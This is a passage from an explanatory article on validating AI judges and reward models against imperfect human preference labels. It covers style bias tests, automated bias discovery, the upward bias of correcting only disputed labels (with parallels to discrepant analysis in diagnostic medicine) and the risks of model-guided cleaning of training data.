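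A model can write the reference answer, as long as people check that it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. With a deliberately wrong reference, it fell to 0.21. Existing references are worth checking too, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers in MT-Bench were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

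In the same study, judges marked wrong responses as correct more often when the responses were their own. The gap was widest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own as the reference, and a human-written reference narrowed it. Some apparent self-preference may therefore be the judge repeating a mistake it made when answering. A judge that produces a wrong answer will accept the same answer from any model, but that answer appears more often in the judge's own responses.

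These judges are old, and a current one can answer many more questions, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports the same pattern. JEV was within about two points of GPT-6 where the verdict was visible in the text, for example on whether a response refused a harmful request. It trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work something out.

A researcher with a disagreement set can have the judge answer each prompt that has a checkable answer, then compare its judging error rates on the prompts it answered correctly and the ones it answered incorrectly. If the judging errors are concentrated on the prompts it answered incorrectly, a reference answer or a stronger judge will probably help more than an instruction to ignore length or tone.

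### Editing the responses to test for a cause

Comparing disagreements with agreements can't establish why the model made its choices. Long responses are often more complete than short ones, so a model that favours them may be responding to the content. Editing a response to change its length but not its content can separate the two effects. If the model's preference changes, length was at least part of the reason.

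Revel and colleagues tried this with tone. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone without changing the meaning. They checked the meaning with a text-similarity model and analysed only texts whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only positive sentiment had a detectable effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the rejected response rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, since a 13% rise in the odds turns a 10% chance into about 11%.

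Mistral rewrote whole texts, so it may have changed more than the tone. Revel and colleagues therefore compared texts whose sentiment had changed with those whose sentiment hadn't. This makes the result more convincing than the original regression, but it still isn't a clean experiment.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controlled style more tightly. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, above the correct one.

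The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
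|---|---|---|---|
| Right: concise | same style | misleading | misleading |
| Right: detailed | helpful | same style | misleading |
| Right: detailed, Markdown | helpful | helpful | same style |

In the misleading comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, one of the best reward models picked the right response in only 46.6% of them, which is worse than chance.

Results from 2026 are much better but uneven. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tested three judges on 500 of the prompts. GPT-6 was right in 91.8% of the same-style comparisons and 90.1% of the misleading ones, while JEV's accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 76.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model, was right in 70.6% of the misleading comparisons, although it had scored 94.0% on RewardBench, higher than GPT-6. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy on ordinary pairs would have missed this weakness.

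Averaging over styles can also hide the problem. On general-knowledge prompts, JEV beat GPT-6 by 10.1 points when the right answer was more elaborate, but trailed by 9.1 points when the wrong answer was. Averaging these figures would make the two judges look about equally good. JEV's confidence was also of little use for detecting these errors. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, its error rate rose from 1.5% when the style was helpful to 7.9% when it was misleading.

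The edits in RM-Bench change content as well as style. Correct answers to general-knowledge prompts average about 40 tokens (short pieces of text) in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, so the detailed version contains more information. Comparing the two detailed versions isolates style better, because GPT-4o made the plain one by removing the Markdown. Since the labels record correctness or safety, choosing the wrong response because of its style is clearly a mistake.

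In the length example, a researcher could take the 120 disagreements in which the model chose the longer response, shorten that response without removing substance, and run the model again. Any rewriting will change some close verdicts, so the researcher should also test paraphrases of the same responses that keep the original length. If shortening changes the verdict in 40 pairs and paraphrasing changes it in 10, length probably decided about 30 of the 120. People should judge the edited pairs too, as they did for Bharadwaj and colleagues, because an edit that makes a response worse ought to change the verdict.

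### Describing patterns automatically

Each of these tests needs a suspected pattern to begin with, and researchers mostly suspect biases they have read about. Several newer methods search for patterns without a list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed one for human labels and first released it in 2025. It has four steps:

1. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, processes both responses. The method subtracts one list from the other.
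2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Each feature is then likely to represent one recognisable difference.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method drops the feature if the results don't match.
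4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with the difference in length held constant.

This resembles the attribute weights that Cao and colleagues fitted to AI judges, except that nobody chooses the attributes in advance. On seven datasets, the features predicted labels better than guessing, with about two thirds of the improvement that a trained reward model achieved. In one dataset, some labellers had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for inactive features.

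The results differed sharply between datasets. On LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Flippant jokes helped a response on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in the helpful-and-harmless data. A reward model trained on LMArena votes would therefore disagree systematically with the helpful-and-harmless labels about jokes, even though neither group of labellers had made a mistake.

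Movva and colleagues studied only the labels. Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how the same features affected the choices of people and of three AI judges, to find out where models and people differ. They found two patterns that are not on the usual list of biases. All three judges favoured responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People were also at least seven percentage points more favourable than the judges to responses that treated a situation as a matter of personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy.

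These descriptions explain only a small part of a judge's choices. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how well features predicted the judges' choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sparse autoencoder produced 18 features with reliable descriptions, but they scored only 0.61 to 0.66. Features trained to predict the judges' choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a reliable description. Both studies also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, because embeddings capture style and topic much better than correctness. The methods would therefore miss the kind of error that Krumdick and colleagues found.

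Other methods use a language model to propose biases and then test them. *BiasScope* (2026) adds known biases to responses to cause mistakes by an AI judge. A second model analyzes the mistakes and suggests further biases, and the method keeps those that also affect the judge on a separate test set. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a reward model's preferences and checks them with edited responses. Starting from 50 pairs, it found six likely weaknesses in one reward model, including a preference for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A sample of 50 pairs can reveal a weakness but is too small to measure how often it affects the model's preferences.

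Anyone who searches a disagreement set this way should look for patterns in one half of the pairs and test them on the other half. Both halves should include pairs from the agreement set. If each of 32 features has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the search will produce an average of 1.6 false patterns. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features, so each feature is tested at about 0.16%.

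Someone still has to read the pairs behind each description. In Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts were unrelated to sustainability, so the labellers had probably rejected irrelevant advice. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability, even in replies to people who ask about it.

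## Correcting scores and training data after review

If only the labels that reviewers found wrong in the disagreement set are corrected, the model's new score will be too high, even if every verdict is right. The model still gets credit for the cases where it agreed with a wrong label, because those cases were not reviewed.

### Why the corrected score is too high

In the running example, the labels are wrong on 25% of 1,000 pairs, the model is wrong on 15%, and their errors are independent. The model agrees with 675 labels, so its measured accuracy is 67.5%. Perfect review of the other 325 pairs shows that the model was right on about 213 of them, which raises its score to 88.75%. This is 3.75 percentage points above its true accuracy of 85%, because the score still counts as correct the pairs where the model and the label are both wrong.

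With e for the label error rate, m for the model's and s for the rate of shared errors, the two scores are

original score = 1 − e − m + 2s

score after correcting the disagreements = 1 − m + s

The model's true accuracy is 1 − m, where m is its error rate. Correcting only the disagreements overstates this accuracy by s, the share of cases where the model and the label are both wrong. Anything that makes them err together more often increases the overstatement.

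| Shared errors per 1,000 pairs | Original score | Score after correcting the disagreements | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 (independent errors) | 67.5% | 88.75% | 85% |
| 80 (a common bias) | 76% | 93% | 85% |
| 150 (every model error is shared) | 90% | 100% | 85% |

In the last row, the model gets a perfect score while making 150 mistakes, and the uncorrected labels would have given a better estimate. One-sided correction brings the score closer to the truth only if fewer than a third of the label errors (about 83 here) are shared.

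The review supports some conclusions regardless of how many errors the model and the labels share. In the first row, the model is right on at most 88.75% of pairs, since shared errors can only lower that figure. It is also 10 points more accurate than the labels, because it was right in about 100 more of the disagreements than the labels were.

Ranking several models on the corrected labels is riskier. Suppose a second model also errs on 15% of pairs, independently of the first model and of the labels. Both score 67.5% on the original labels. After reviewers correct the first model's disagreements, the first model scores 88.75% and the second 82.4%, although they are equally accurate. The gap arises because the first model agrees with all the remaining wrong labels, which the second model usually contradicts.

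### Adding an estimate from the agreement set

The remedy is to subtract the shared errors, which requires an estimate from randomly chosen controls:

accuracy = A × (1 − g) + D × q

The model's corrected accuracy is estimated as A(1 − g) + Dq, where A and D are the shares of all pairs in the agreement and disagreement sets, g is the share of controls with a shared error, and q is the share of disagreements in which the model was right. If reviewers judge all 325 disagreements and find 6 shared errors in 100 controls, the estimate is 0.675 × 0.94 + 0.325 × 0.654, or 84.7%. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the 88.75% obtained by assuming no shared errors is too high.

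Reviewing only 100 of the disagreements widens the margin to about 4 points. A random sample of 200 pairs from the whole 1,000 would give a margin nearly as narrow, at 4.4 points, so someone who wants only the score doesn't need the disagreement set. Splitting the reviews between the two sets makes sense for someone who also wants to study the errors, because it finds about 40 model errors and 71 labeller errors, compared with 30 and 50 in the random sample.

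### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s when evaluating DNA tests for chlamydia. They compared the new tests with an established method such as laboratory culture, which also made mistakes, so a good new test could look poor. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical case in which a test that detects 98% of infections appears to detect 67.1%.

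Researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, corrected the reference result accordingly, and recalculated the new test's performance. They called this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that it overestimates both sensitivity (the share of infected people a test detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears), even when the third test is perfect. Defenders of the method replied that its specificity estimates were typically less biased than those based on culture alone. Hadgu (2001) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*, whose subtitle describes the method with the words "biased" and "unscientific". Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends predictably on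 how accurate the tests are.

Hawkins and colleagues show that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but that either the raw or the corrected figure can be closer to the truth. They recommend also running the third test on a random selection of the agreed cases, and illustrate this with invented results for 3,000 samples.

| New test | Established test | Samples | Retested | Infected, according to a perfect third test |
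|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1,800 | 200 | 95% |
| positive | negative | 600 | 200 | 40% |
| negative | positive | 200 | 200 | 15% |
| negative | negative | 400 | 200 | 15% |

The new test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against the established test. Hawkins and colleagues estimate it at 95.6% using all four rows. Correcting only the two middle rows would give 98.6%, because that correction leaves out the 15% of infections among the samples that were negative on both tests and the healthy people who tested positive on both. The researchers calculate that the 800 retests are as informative as about 1,450 would be if the samples weren't sorted into four groups.

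The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to report figures revised by discrepant resolution. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed samples alone, and asks for a reliable third test on at least some of the agreed ones. It says that resolving the disputes can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. This claim is too strict for plain accuracy, because the difference in percentage points can be calculated from the disputed samples, as in the running example. The claim does hold for sensitivity and specificity, because they depend on how many people are really infected, which can't be known without retesting some of the agreed samples.

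The guidance is also relevant to using a second AI to settle disagreements. The FDA says that the third test's results provide little or no usable information about the new test's performance if the third test isn't a recognised reference standard, and that repeating either original test provides none.

The FDA warns against discarding ambiguous results. One option it offers is to calculate performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. An evaluator of preference pairs can do much the same. If reviewers find no winner in 40 of the 325 disagreements, counting all 40 for the model and then all 40 against it gives two scores that are 4 percentage points apart.

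The statistical literature has largely accepted the criticism. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on testing without a perfect reference and concluded that discrepant analysis is "typically not recommended". It also said that versions with a sample of agreed cases need more research. That caution is reasonable when the third test makes mistakes, because the formulas in Hawkins and colleagues' example assume that it makes none.

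Evaluations of diagnostic tests still differ in whether they correct scores after review. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 discrepant results, left 34 unresolved, and reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its discrepancies and published the findings, but calculated the panel's performance from the original results. Researchers evaluating AI models could easily adopt the second approach, which lets readers see both the raw agreement and the evidence about the labels.

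### The same design in AI evaluation

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* used discrepant analysis on labels of factual consistency, not preference. It kept the original label as "gold" wherever an ensemble of language models agreed with it, and used the experts' verdict everywhere else. The ensemble agreed with 458 of the 640 original labels (71.6%). The experts sided with the ensemble on another 84, which raised its score to 84.7%.

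Nobody reviewed the 458 agreements, so 84.7% is a ceiling. If 5% of those labels are wrong, the true figure is about 81%. The paper's main conclusion, that language models are better than the original labels suggest, is much more likely to hold than the exact score. The ensemble's true accuracy would be 71.6% or lower only if at least 84 of the labels it agreed with (18%) were wrong. The overall label error rate would then be at least 26%, twice what the experts found.

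Small differences between models are less reliable. One study metric, ROC AUC, measures how well a model ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones. On the original labels, a classifier trained to recognise when one text follows from another scored 0.93 and GPT-4 scored 0.81. On the gold labels, the classifier scored 0.91 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. GPT-4 was part of the ensemble that determined which labels the experts saw, and the classifier wasn't, so the design alone could explain GPT-4's lead of 0.02. The classifier stayed ahead on accuracy, at 87% compared with 83%.

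Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, made a similar correction when validating an AI judge. They asked 17 language models for code that can't exist, such as a program that uses an unpublished software package, and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify each response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every response where the judge disagreed with them and settled on a final label. They calculated the agreement, 94%, only after this review. These labels are also based on facts, not preferences.

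That procedure can raise agreement but not lower it, because nobody re-examined the responses on which the judge and the people already agreed. The review also wasn't blind, because the reviewers knew that the judge had contradicted the first label. If the final labels are right wherever they differ from the judge's, the judge's accuracy on this sample is at most 94%. If the judge and the people were both wrong on seven of the 130 responses where they agree, its accuracy would fall to 89%.

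The eight disputes that remained after review show how the judge errs. In five, it reported a hallucination where the final label was "correct", and in three it mistook a hallucination for a refusal. A few points of judge error wouldn't change the study's broad findings, because hallucination rates ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst, but it could easily reorder models that are a point or two apart.

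Dasu and colleagues also used a simpler check for another set of labels, which record how a hallucination shows up in the code. They labelled 30 responses without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it on 29. The sample is small, but the agreement rate includes no corrections in the judge's favour.

### Dropping, flipping and down-weighting

Developers can also use a disagreement set to clean training data. They can drop the disputed labels, flip them to match the model, or give them less weight in training. The table compares these options in the running example, along with a perfect human review of all the disputed labels. The last column shows how many of the remaining wrong labels repeat a mistake by the model used for cleaning.

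| What happens to the 325 disputed labels | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Wrong labels that repeat the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 15% |
| Half weight | 838 (weighted) | 144 (weighted) | 17% | 26% |
| Flip all | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 100% |
| Drop all | 675 | 37 | 6% | 100% |
| Review and correct | 1,000 | 37 | 4% | 100% |

Every option reduces the share of wrong labels. Dropping the disputed examples reduces it more than flipping their labels, but removes a third of the data. Flipping is most attractive when nearly all the disputed labels are wrong, which may be true of the strongest disagreements.

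The last column is less encouraging. Before cleaning, most of the wrong labels were unrelated to the model's mistakes, and such errors partly cancel out over many pairs. Any wrong labels that survive cleaning match the model's own mistakes. If those mistakes have a common cause, such as a preference for confident answers, the next model can learn it as a rule. The last row shows that human review of the disagreements doesn't solve this.

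### What cleaning has achieved

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* has the best-controlled experiment, again on factual consistency. The researchers trained small classifiers on data from the same four datasets, after removing or flipping the labels that the ensemble contradicted with high confidence. This improved performance by up to 4%, averaged over five training runs. The gains grew with the confidence threshold, and flipping worked better than removal when the threshold was high. Removing or flipping random labels gave no such benefit, so the gains didn't come merely from a smaller training set or a little added noise. However, the test labels came from the discrepant analysis described above, so they still contain any errors that the ensemble shared with the original labels. This may slightly favour classifiers trained to agree with the ensemble.

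In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to correct preference data. They had GPT-4 choose the better response four times for each pair in a version of the helpful-and-harmless data.

| GPT-4's result | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the label, at least 3 times in 4 | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| Opposite choice | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| Split two to two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
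| Toxic chosen response | 634 | 0.8% |
| Identical or empty responses | 602 | 0.8% |

Liu and colleagues removed the last three groups, which made up under 5% of the pairs. They describe the "opposite" pairs as correctly labelled and retained, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's choice replaced the human label on those 20,938 pairs. The gains could therefore come from removing a small share of the data or from relabelling more than a quarter of it.

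They trained two language models on the original and the cleaned data and scored their responses with Starling-34B, a reward model. On mixed prompts, the average score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for one model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for the other. Scores improved consistently for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but no person judged the responses, and a reward model may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

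Cleaning also changed what the data covered. In one harmlessness test set, it removed the 903 of 2,307 pairs (39%) that GPT-4 had categorized as "toxic". Some of these probably had no acceptable response, so removing them makes sense. But a score on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how a reward model chooses between two bad answers.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, clean data according to disagreements between people, with no AI judge involved. Their method works as follows:

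1. Estimate which response is better in each pair from the votes of several labellers.
2. Estimate each labeller's reliability from how often they match those answers.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more influence to the reliable labellers, and repeat until the results settle.
4. Drop the pairs for which the final answer is a tie.
5. Weight the others by how strongly the reliable labellers agree.

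The weight is

½ × [1 + tanh(1 − H)]

where H is the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. With five equally reliable labellers, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 for a 5–0 vote, 0.64 for 4–1 and 0.51 for 3–2. A nearly even split therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using two language models, three training methods and two benchmarks that automatically compare responses with GPT-4's. Of the 36 results, 32 improved and four fell by up to 1.1 percentage points. The largest gains were with SimPO, a training method that had done badly on HelpSteer2. Training Llama 3 8B on that dataset with SimPO had cut its win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. The new method raised this to 25.6%, still below the win rate before training.

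They also tested the two parts of the method separately, using Llama 3 8B and MultiPref. The figures are win rates.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote count | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weighting only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Re-estimated answers only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Down-weighting alone had almost no benefit. Most of the improvement came from re-estimating the answers, which raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29% and so removed many more disputed pairs from training. Removing the pairs labellers felt least confident about helped less than the full method.

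### When a model edits the labels it learns from

Using a model to clean its own training data can strengthen a bias without anyone noticing. In the earlier response-length example, which uses invented counts, labellers chose the longer response in 73% of the pairs with a clear difference in length, and the model did in 81%. Flipping the disputed labels would raise the share of labels favouring the longer response from 73% to 81%. Dropping the disputed pairs would raise it to 90%, above the model's own rate, because 358 of the 398 remaining pairs favour the longer response. A developer might drop the pairs because that seems more cautious, and end up with a stronger bias than flipping the labels would produce.

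The effect on minority preferences can be more extreme. Suppose a prompt doesn't reveal which style the user wants, and labellers prefer the brief response in 600 of 1,000 similar pairs and the detailed one in the other 400, all without mistakes. A reward model that fits these labels gives the brief response a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to scoring it 0.41 points higher. The model therefore prefers the brief response in every pair, and its disagreement set is exactly the 400 labels from people who wanted detail.

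If a developer drops or flips those 400 labels, the data will show unanimous support for brevity, and the next model can keep increasing its margin throughout training. Giving the 400 labels half weight raises the apparent support for brevity from 60% to 75%, and halving the weight again raises it to 86%. Each round leaves less evidence in the data that some people want detail, even though none of the original labels was wrong.

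Estimating the reliability of labellers can have a similar effect. Suppose a labeller prefers brief responses where most people prefer long ones, and length decides 40% of the pairs. If they agree with the consensus on 10% of those pairs and 90% of the rest, their overall agreement is 58%. The method would then give their votes less influence on every pair, including those with factual errors, which they judge as well as anyone else. Huang and colleagues say that the estimated "true" preference is a statistical summary and not meant to impose one correct answer. But their method still trains the language model on a single winner per pair, and the pairs it drops or down-weights are the ones people disagreed on.

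There is still evidence that cleaning helps, despite these risks. Many labels are plainly wrong, and there is little reason to train a chatbot to answer a request for study advice with "That's a tough one." In the *RLTHF* experiment on the helpful-and-harmless data, flipping every label that contradicted a reward model's preference gave better results than keeping the original labels. But the preference experiments relied on automatic scoring, which may reward the same habits that the cleaning introduced, and average scores can rise while the model serves a minority worse. The evidence is strongest for factual labels, where there is a right answer to restore and experts checked at least part of the test data.

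It therefore makes sense to flip a label only when a person or a reliable check has confirmed it is wrong, and to drop a pair only for a reason that doesn't depend on the model's preference, such as an empty response. Where several people have voted on a close or contested pair, developers can train the reward model to predict the split, such as 60 to 40, instead of a single winner. They should also save the original labels so they can undo the cleaning if the model that guided it turns out to be biased.

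The test data needs more protection than the training data. If a developer flips every label that a model disagrees with in both sets, that model will score 100% on the test, whatever its real accuracy. The FDA warns against the equivalent in medicine, where a new diagnostic test's results can help set the standard used to judge it. A fair comparison of cleaned and uncleaned training data uses fresh labels from people with different preferences, with no model selecting or editing them. It reports the results for each group as well as the average.
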